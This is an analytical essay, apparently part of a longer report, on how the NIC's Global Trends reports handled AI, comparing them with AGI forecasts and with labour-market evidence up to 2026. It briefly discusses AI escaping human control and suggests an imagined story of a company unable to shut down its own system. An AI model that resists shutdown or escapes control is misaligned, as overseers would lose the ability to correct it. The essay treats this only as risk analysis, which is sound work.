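The NIC's focus on states and societies may also help explain why it overlooked AI beyond human control. In his opening letter to the 2017 report, NIC chairman Gregory Treverton wrote that it revolved around the changing nature of power and the resulting stress within and between countries. In such an analysis, technology matters because it strengthens an army, a company or a terrorist, so a system that serves nobody is easy to overlook. But the NIC also covered pandemics and solar storms, which serve nobody either, so its focus cannot be the whole explanation.

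The acknowledgements only partly support the idea that the NIC consulted the wrong people. In 2021, it thanked John Ikenberry of Princeton and 38 other scholars, most of them specialists in international relations, for workshops and criticism over three years. It named far fewer technologists, but they included DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States, and Jason Matheny, who had published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007. The companies that hosted reviews of the 2012 draft included Google and Numenta, which was trying to build machine intelligence modelled on the brain. The NIC therefore had contact with people who could have raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, but the acknowledgements do not show whether anyone did, or whether editors cut what they wrote.

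Disagreement among researchers is well documented in the White House's range of dates and the NIC's own note that the emergence of AGI was "unclear". The evidence that this disagreement kept the NIC from discussing loss of control is weaker. Economists disagreed about whether automation would cause lasting unemployment, and in 2021 the NIC presented both views in a box. It could have done the same for loss of control.

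### Whether the near-silence was reasonable

The first point in the NIC's defense is that nobody had lost control of an AI system in the relevant sense, and no system in 2012 or 2017 came close to having the abilities that the argument requires. Many experts did not expect such systems within the periods the reports covered. The NIC also had to cover the whole world in a document that busy officials might read, so it had reason to heed Kent's warning against long lists of possibilities. There was also no obvious policy to recommend, since researchers had only begun to work on the problem.

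However, the NIC did not require strong evidence or high odds to discuss other dangers. It wrote in the 2012 report that crippling solar storms recur at intervals of less than a century. An event that happens on average once a century has roughly a one in six chance of happening between 2012 and 2030. An analyst in 2017 might have put the chance of AGI by about 2040 at only 20 percent, far below the survey's figure, and the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent, for a combined chance of 2 percent. That is much lower than the figure for solar storms, but people recover from a failed electric grid, and they might not recover from losing control of AGI.

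The NIC could easily have covered the subject by adding one more imaginary news story to the 2017 report, about a company that found it could not shut down one of its own systems. The story would have shown officials what kind of existential risk the report was referring to, without committing the NIC to a forecast.

The 2012 report's silence on the risk was reasonable, since few engineers supported the argument for it and AlexNet was only weeks old when the NIC finished its work. The 2017 report is harder to defend because the NIC had concluded that the risk was real. It should have either spent at least a paragraph on how such a catastrophe might happen or, if it didn't believe the risk was real, left out the sentence saying so.

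The 2021 report's near-silence was the least reasonable. In 2016 the White House had asked researchers what would indicate that AGI might be approaching. One of their answers was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn others quickly. Their example was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then soon learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. In 2020 GPT-3 showed a similar ability when it picked up new tasks from a few examples. This was the kind of sign the White House had advised the government to watch for, though it was not AGI. The NIC still only mentioned the possibility of runaway AI.

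## What other forecasters expected of AI in the same years

The NIC never predicted a date for AGI. Other forecasters did, some within months of each *Global Trends* report, so readers can check whether the NIC was behind its contemporaries or just as uncertain as they were.

### Experts in 2012 and 2013

In November 2012, a month before the 2012 report came out, Müller and Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford, began asking experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 replied. They asked each person to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

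The answers varied widely. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late choices raised the average year for a 50 percent chance to 2081. Seven people thought the chance would never reach 50 percent.

The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the replies came from people at two conferences on AGI. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, meaning those among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. But those 29 gave a median of 2050, only ten years later than the median for the whole sample.

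The NIC was writing about the world of 2030. A straight line between the experts' median dates for a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance gives a little over a quarter by 2030. This estimate is crude, but it is higher than the chance of a crippling solar storm, which the NIC did discuss.

The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed did no better than the NIC at predicting how AI would improve. The survey asked them to choose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most. About 40 percent chose neural networks, fewer than the 48 percent who chose cognitive science, although AlexNet, a neural network, had won the ImageNet contest only months earlier.

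### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

In May and June 2016, while the NIC was preparing its 2017 report, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the field's two main conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom had used. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

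Again the respondents disagreed widely. Those who had gone to university in Asia gave a 50 percent chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, so a policymaker could not have resolved the disagreement by consulting only the most eminent respondents.

The 2017 report looked ahead to about 2035, and linear interpolation between the two dates gives a chance of roughly a fifth by then. The researchers also assessed the danger that the NIC called "real" but did not explain. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, and 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI.

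These results came out four months after the NIC's report, but the NIC could have used Müller and Bostrom's, which seem to be the source of the 2040 figure that the White House cited in 2016.

On jobs, the NIC was closer to the researchers. The researchers gave even odds that machines could drive trucks by 2027 and do retail work by 2031. The NIC's claim that self-driving vehicles would end the need for truck drivers in the near term was more confident, but not far out of line.

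### Why a change of wording moved the date

Grace and her co-authors worded the question differently for some of the researchers, asking when machines could be built to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The forecast for a 50 percent chance was 122 years away, compared with 45 years when the question was about tasks.

The two questions should have similar answers, because a job is made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. The same gap appeared in two later surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who report the third survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know the cause but suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such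 as surgeon, and thinking about a specific job may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have answered when employers would actually replace their staff, although the question asked when they could.

A date for AGI is therefore of little use without the exact question. This partly excuses the NIC for not giving one, since the choice of definition moves the date by several decades and a single year would not have shown that.

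### Forecasts available in early 2021

By March 2021 the NIC had much more to draw on. In late 2019 Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had criticised *Global Trends* in 2012, and other researchers surveyed AI specialists, who gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks that people could then do. The full results appeared only after the NIC's report, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

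Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach and tried to calculate a date from trends in computing. She forecast "transformative AI", which she defined by its effects. As she explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out in detail, worked roughly as follows:

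1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Cotra used a figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Assume that a transformative system needs about ten times as much, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's.
3. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. Cotra did this in six ways. The lowest estimate, 10²⁴ operations, is what a brain performs while a child grows up. The highest, 10⁴¹, covers all the animals in evolutionary history.
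4. Assume that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, that computing halves in price about every two and a half years, and that companies spend more and more on training.
5. Find the year in which the falling cost meets the rising budget.

Cotra weighted the six estimates by how plausible she found them and arrived at a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When she released the work in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still "very much in flux". Her highest training estimate is a hundred quadrillion times her lowest, which is a good reason to distrust any exact year.

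Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities of future events, gave an earlier date. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) records a median of 2036 for the first AGI, with the middle half of the forecast between 2029 and 2059. The test was easier than Cotra's, and a system could pass it without being able to run a warehouse. A single system had to pass for human in conversation, score at least 600 on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, do well on a set of language puzzles and play an old video game.

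Metaculus forecasters also tended to be overconfident about AI. According to *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, the answers to 14 of 16 numerical questions fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 50% chance, when only about half should have. The misses were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic about the pace of AI, so the range around 2036 was probably too narrow in both directions.

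Cotra's figures imply a somewhat more than 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, the end of the period the NIC report covered. The Metaculus figures imply a more than 50% chance of AGI, which Metaculus defined less demandingly, by the same year. Serious forecasters therefore thought AGI might well arrive within that period.

### How the forecasts moved after 2021

Grace and various colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of beating people at every task barely changed, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved to 2047. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

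Cotra's estimate also proved too late, mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later data. She had been roughly right about the price of computing and how much companies would spend. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent. With some smaller errors included, her assumptions implied that the effective computing power available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, the world would reach that level in about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had researched least, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

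Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the 2016 researchers' forecasts for particular tasks and shows that they expected some advances too late and others too early. They expected a program that could write simple Python algorithms by 2026, but one existed in 2021. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2021, but that had not happened by then. The NIC in 2012 had likewise assumed that physical work would be automated first.

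Forecasters still disagree in 2026, and much of their disagreement is still about definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares three forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report* without defining it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over the coding at an AI company in 2028. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050, but for a demanding standard that requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

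The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test than the one quoted in 2021. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives its median forecast in October 2022 as 2040. By February 2025 the median was 2030, and in April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, it was August 2032. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

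| Date of forecast | Source | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Machines do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machines do every or almost every task | not given here | 2060 |
| 2020 | Cotra | AI makes the economy grow ten times as fast | 2031 | 2052 |
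| February 2021 | Metaculus | One system passes four tests | a few years | 2036 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Same as in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | not given here | 2050 |

Like the NIC, which tended to underestimate rates of change, many people who forecast AI for a living have continued to underestimate its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

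### The US commission and the British Ministry of Defence

Two official publications make a fairer comparison with the Global Trends reports than surveys and forecasting sites, which have an easier task. A government office has to write about the whole world and defend every sentence.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, published its final report in March 2021, the same month as the NIC's. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Jason Matheny, whom the NIC thanked for his help, was one of its 15 members. The commission gave no date for AGI either, but it went further than the NIC by calling on the government to monitor progress towards more general AI and to invest in keeping such systems aligned with human goals and values.

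The commission was far more specific than the NIC about war. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The NIC had described the danger of automated escalation well but had proposed nothing of this kind. The commission also recognised the importance of chips, and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making them. Its job was to recommend policy, which the NIC avoids, so it had more reason to be concrete. Still, the NIC's neglect of computing power looks worse in comparison with the commission's report, which came out the same month.

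The British Ministry of Defence publishes a series similar to the NIC's, called *Global Strategic Trends*. In the 2014 edition, the ministry thought robots were likely to be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014. This was a bolder claim than the NIC had made in its 2012 report about robots outside factories, though it was for a date fifteen years later. In the 2018 edition, *The Future Starts Today*, the ministry looked ahead to 2050 and gave AI a larger role in both work and war.

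### Should anyone score scenarios?

Defenders of *Global Trends* think this comparison overlooks the value of the series, which is that it makes busy people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. On this view, putting a probability on each scenario might even do harm, because readers would study the most likely one and skip the rest. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, wrote in June 2021 that officials, scholars and business people around the world looked to the series. The Japan Times' *The NIC's crystal ball* (2013) called the 2012 report required reading for every national leader, while accepting that the outcome was unknowable.

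Philip Tetlock and other forecasting researchers reply that people can learn from a statement only if some event could contradict it. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives AGI by 2040 a 30 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. If AGI arrives by then, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.90. If it does not, they score 0.09 and almost zero. One question reveals little about who forecasts better, but the difference becomes apparent over dozens of questions.

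Using numbers also prevents the kind of misunderstanding that Kent described. Barbara Mellers, whose team studied more than a million numerical forecasts, told the National Academies that phrases such as "medium confidence" can cause the same kind of misunderstanding.

Researchers have scored forecasts that look up to 25 years ahead, despite the more serious objection that such forecasts take too long to check. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, analysed probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise therefore helps with some forecasts over such long periods, and only scoring them can show which.

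Analysts can also check their forecasts sooner by adding predictions for the next year or two. Benaich does this in the *State of AI Report* and grades himself each autumn. Lee reports that Benaich counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Benaich's "AGI 2027" will be much harder to grade because it lacks a definition.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the defence of scenarios does not apply to the forecasts the NIC made outside them, such as its claim about new jobs.

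The scenarios can also fail by their defenders' own standard. Horowitz told The Washington Times that the NIC saw the threat from non-state groups growing in the 1990s but lacked the imagination to foresee anything like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Similarly, the NIC saw the trend in AI by 2017 but never wrote a scenario in which AI advanced very quickly, which was the future its readers most needed help imagining.

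### What a probability would have added in 2021

Suppose an official in 2021 was considering a $2 billion programme to train government staff to test advanced AI systems. The programme would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2040 but would be useless otherwise, so it would be worth the money if the chance of AGI by then was above 10 percent. The official could not judge from the NIC's "unclear" whether the chance was that high. The official could judge from either Cotra's figures or those on Metaculus, and would reach the same conclusion from both, even though one is about twice the other.

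Cotra told Filan that people should still be very uncertain after reading her estimate. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for a chance of tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would spend more on risks from AI and could direct the money to particular institutions and methods, since those that existed in 2021 would probably still matter. If transformative AI was 40 to 80 years away, Open Philanthropy would do better to support broad education, because the people who would build the technology might still be children or not yet born.

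A government faces the same choice between dealing with today's companies and preparing for an industry that does not yet exist. If the NIC had published a probability for AGI, it would have had to define the term, and officials might have trusted the number too much. It could have guarded against that by printing a range, such as 10 to 50 percent, with a sentence on why experts disagreed. Much of what the commission recommended, including the policy on chips, did not require a forecast of AGI, because narrower AI was reason enough. The number would have mattered most for the danger that the NIC mentioned only as "runaway AI", because officials had no other way to judge whether they could wait to prepare for it.

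## Economic claims compared with events since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, twenty months after the last of the three reports. Language models have since spread through office work quickly enough for economists to look for effects on jobs, so the NIC's main economic claims can now be compared with data. The forecast periods still have four years to run for the 2012 report, about nine for the 2017 report and 14 for the 2021 report. "Borne out" and "contradicted" in this table therefore refer to events up to December 2026.

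| Claim | Report | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automation could make factory workers in rich countries redundant | 2012 | Contradicted on who would feel AI first |
| Care robots will perform only specialised functions | 2012 | Borne out, with four years left |
| Self-driving vehicles will soon end the need for truck and taxi drivers | 2017 | Contradicted for the near term |
| Automation threatens white-collar jobs too | 2017 | Borne out as a threat; too early for losses on a large scale |
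| Fears of widespread displacement are unfounded | 2017 | No mass displacement yet; too early |
| Factory automation may close the usual route out of poverty | 2017 | Too early |
| AI will create some fields of work and eliminate others | 2021 | Too vague to judge |
| Retraining can limit unemployment | 2021 | Too early |
| Automation will spread quickly in ageing countries | 2021 | Borne out |
| Those who already collect the most data will have an advantage | 2021 | Contradicted for language models; too early elsewhere |

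### Office work before manual work

In 2012 the NIC expected machines to replace factory workers and did not mention office staff. Large language models reversed that order, partly because they learn from text and computer code, which people had already put online in enormous quantities. Nobody had collected a comparable record of how it feels to grip a wet plate or turn over a patient in bed. A company can also run thousands of copies of a trained language model in a data centre, whereas it has to buy every robot it wants to use. Much desk work is also easy to check. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a model can learn from millions of attempts, while a robot that learns by trial and error with physical objects is slow and expensive to train.

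The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The NIC's 2012 report likewise described robots as clumsy, but it did not account for the other half of his observation, which implied that desk work might be easier to automate than housework.

By 2025 AI systems could match very able people at some kinds of desk work. In July of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

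Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI system that worked through very hard published medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It reached the right diagnosis in about 85 percent of them. Physicians averaged 20 percent on a sample of the cases, but they had to work without the colleagues or reference materials they normally have.

Progress in software came earlier. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the best score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

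This evidence does not show that doctors or programmers have lost their jobs. A physician also examines patients, persuades them to take their medicine and is responsible for mistakes. Studies of automatable work from 2013 to 2016 had already made the general point that machines take over tasks, and that the effect on a job depends on which tasks remain.

### Factory workers and robots

The NIC counted over 1.2 million factory robots in 2012. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry association, puts the number at 5 million in 2025, an increase of about 11 percent a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025.

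Workers still far outnumber robots, however. Manufacturing has a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 workers. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066, or one for every nine. These averages suggest that a factory with no workers would be very unusual, though they cannot show whether one exists.

In the United States, the jobs lost since ChatGPT's release were mainly in offices. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The rest of the economy includes everything from hospitals to building sites, so these figures do not prove that factory workers did well. In *Workforce in motion*, a study from McKinsey's research institute, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the jobs that decline over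 the next decade to be mainly in office support, retail, sales, transport and logistics.

The NIC therefore got the order wrong in 2012. But it wrote only that automation "could" make more factory workers redundant, and that remains possible.

The NIC's claim about care robots, which has four years left to run, has held up better so far. The NIC wrote that such robots will perform only specialised functions, and the International Federation of Robotics does not expect households or factories to widely adopt humanoid robots as general helpers in the near or medium term. Sales of robots for professional services rose by 24 percent in 2025 to almost 250,000, but 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

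In 2021 the NIC wrote that automation would "almost certainly" spread quickly in countries with ageing populations, and so far it has. Germany has the third most robots per worker in the world, behind South Korea and Singapore. In China the number of robots per worker rose by 17 percent in a year, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Ageing may not be the main reason, because South Korea and Germany make a lot of cars and electronics, and those industries were buying robots long before their workers began to retire in large numbers.

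### Driverless taxis

The National Intelligence Council's most specific economic claim in its 2017 report was that self-driving vehicles would eliminate the need for truck and taxi drivers, which it called the most dramatic near-term example of automation. It gave no year, but elsewhere in the report it used "near future" to mean the next five years. By that standard, this should have happened by early 2022, but almost every taxi and truck still had a driver then.

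Driverless cars have since become an ordinary service in some places. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers without a driver in 15 US cities and plans to start in London and Tokyo, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February it provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up by half from a year earlier. If a human driver carries 100 fares a week, Waymo was doing the work of roughly 3,600 drivers in the state, a tiny fraction of the millions of US driving jobs the White House considered exposed to automation in 2016.

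Waymo still needs remote staff, who helped its cars about four times for every 100 rides. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. From July to September, its cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in those three months on revenue of $372 million, so Waymo's own loss is unclear. Waymo's safety record is improving. Hubbard reports 6 collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

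These figures cover city taxis and provide little evidence about trucks. The NIC could still be right about drivers by 2035, but it was wrong that this would happen soon.

### White-collar jobs

In 2017 the NIC warned in its main report that automation threatened jobs at every level, including white-collar services, but judged in its economics annex that fears of widespread displacement were unfounded. The US evidence so far is compatible with both claims. Companies have not laid off office workers in large numbers, but they seem to be hiring fewer young ones.

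It is difficult to tell how much of this is due to AI, because three changes came close together. Many companies, especially in technology, hired heavily during the pandemic and then had more staff than they needed. In March 2022 the US central bank began raising interest rates, which made borrowing to expand more expensive. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Any of the three could explain a fall in hiring after 2022.

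The most detailed attempt to separate them is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed group of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five levels of exposure, based on how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and compared employment across these levels for workers of different ages.

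Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of mass displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, compared with 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe young workers' employment in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would otherwise be. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent.

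Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell because companies hired fewer of them, not because they left or lost their jobs more often. The decline was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Experienced workers in the same occupations provide a useful but imperfect check. A slump in software, for example, should affect them too, and they had no comparable gap. But when a company stops hiring for any reason, people who already have jobs keep them and recent graduates suffer most.

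Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore tested other explanations. They estimated how much worse young workers' employment had done in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, then recalculated the gap after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The ranges here are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Range |
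|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, which is not very surprising because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how expensive borrowing affected office work.

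Education matters much more, since allowing for it halves the gap and leaves a range that includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. Alternatively, language models may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data cannot show which explanation is right, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent of workers with degrees.

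The timing suggests that the end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment had risen about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

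The payroll figures may still exaggerate the national change, because ADP's clients are larger than average and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, with a range from about −6 to +1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

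A study of college graduates supports the same conclusion. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) gave each major a score for AI exposure, based on the occupations its recent graduates had entered before language models became common. They then compared employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation, before and after late 2022. The version that the US Census Bureau released in September 2026 puts the initial decline for the most exposed graduates at 5 percentage points in employment and 13 percent in earnings. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking work in lower-paying sectors.

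Because the scores were fixed in advance, students' and employers' later reactions to AI cannot distort them. Comparing majors removes any change that affected all graduates equally, but it does not by itself separate the effects of AI from those of another shock that hit some majors harder. For example, the end of the technology companies' hiring boom would have hurt computer science graduates in particular.

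In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They projected the growth in white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 forward to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. They attribute the shortfall to workers whom companies never hired in the first place.

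This method does the least to isolate AI, since the gap reflects everything that has happened since 2019. The researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of it. Irwin and Brown also report a more targeted comparison from the same work. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. This effect is much smaller than the headline number suggests, but it is harder to attribute to interest rates alone.

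Other researchers have found little or no effect on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared how employment and pay changed after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily and in those where people use it little. They detected no difference in employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations with heavy use.

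Subtracting in this way removes the general effect of higher interest rates, but not any extra harm to heavy users of AI. The result on pay also conflicts with the payroll study, which found that young people's employment fell while base salaries barely changed. Age may explain why only one study found a fall in employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large decline in their employment hardly affects an occupation's total.

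The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a simpler argument against blaming AI. Young graduates are much more likely than other young people to work in occupations exposed to AI, yet unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years. This is good evidence that AI is not the main reason for young people's difficulties in general, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The payroll data also show that, among occupations that need few graduates, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

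Remote work is another possible explanation for the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss research by Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the effect. In the payroll data, it accounts for only a small part. The two groups used different sources and measured seniority differently, but nobody has yet fully explained the disagreement.

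The NIC was right in 2017 to extend its warning to white-collar work, and the threat is much easier to see now. "Vast swaths" of jobs have not disappeared, and the annex's reassurance has held for almost ten years. But the absence of mass layoffs is less comforting if automation's main effect is to keep people from ever getting a first job.

### New jobs, retraining and productivity

In 2021 the NIC stated that AI would create some fields of work and eliminate others. This is true of almost any important technology, and one new occupation and one lost one would confirm it. The NIC also forecast that new technologies were likely to create more jobs than they destroyed, which is easier to test, though not before 2040. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?* cites an estimate by *The Economist* that investment in AI has already created about one million jobs in the United States.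 Some of these are in building data centres and will last only as long as companies keep building them.

A construction job is also of little use to someone who trained as an accountant, which is why the NIC recommended retraining. Ramírez and colleagues think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so even a worker with the right skills may have to go back to college first.

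There may also be fewer jobs in which people can learn at work. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck described "gateway" occupations, such as secretary and bookkeeper, which give low-paid workers a way into better-paid work. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway occupations, and the government expects demand for all five to decline over the next decade. Retraining for office work will not help people much if the entry-level jobs it leads to no longer exist.

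Irwin and Brown summarise a different remedy from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would help even if retraining failed, but only if there were gains to spend.

The productivity gains from AI are uncertain so far. Some studies have found higher productivity growth in skilled services that use AI heavily, such as software and finance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while others have found no measurable growth in industries that adopted it. Five US companies expect to spend at least $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Building data centres raises output during construction, but it raises productivity only if customers then use them to produce more with the same amount of work.

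One of the council's experts expects the long-term growth to take another five to eight years, arriving between 2031 and 2034. The NIC warned in 2017 and 2021 that the gains might come late, so the delay is consistent with its reports. It is too early to judge the estimate it cited in 2021 that AI could add 1.2 percent a year to the world economy.

### The advantage of having data

In 2021 the NIC expected organisations that already collected and stored large amounts of data to have an advantage in AI. But developers of language models found much of the data they needed on the public web, which their competitors could also use. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had no old store of customer records and now makes one of the strongest models in the world. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has far more personal data but is not among the leaders.

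Money has mattered more than data. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) lists talent, capital and infrastructure as the basis for developing AI. It includes data only as one part of infrastructure, alongside computing systems, electricity and the chips over which the United States and China are competing. US private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's, although the Chinese government also spends heavily. Around 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

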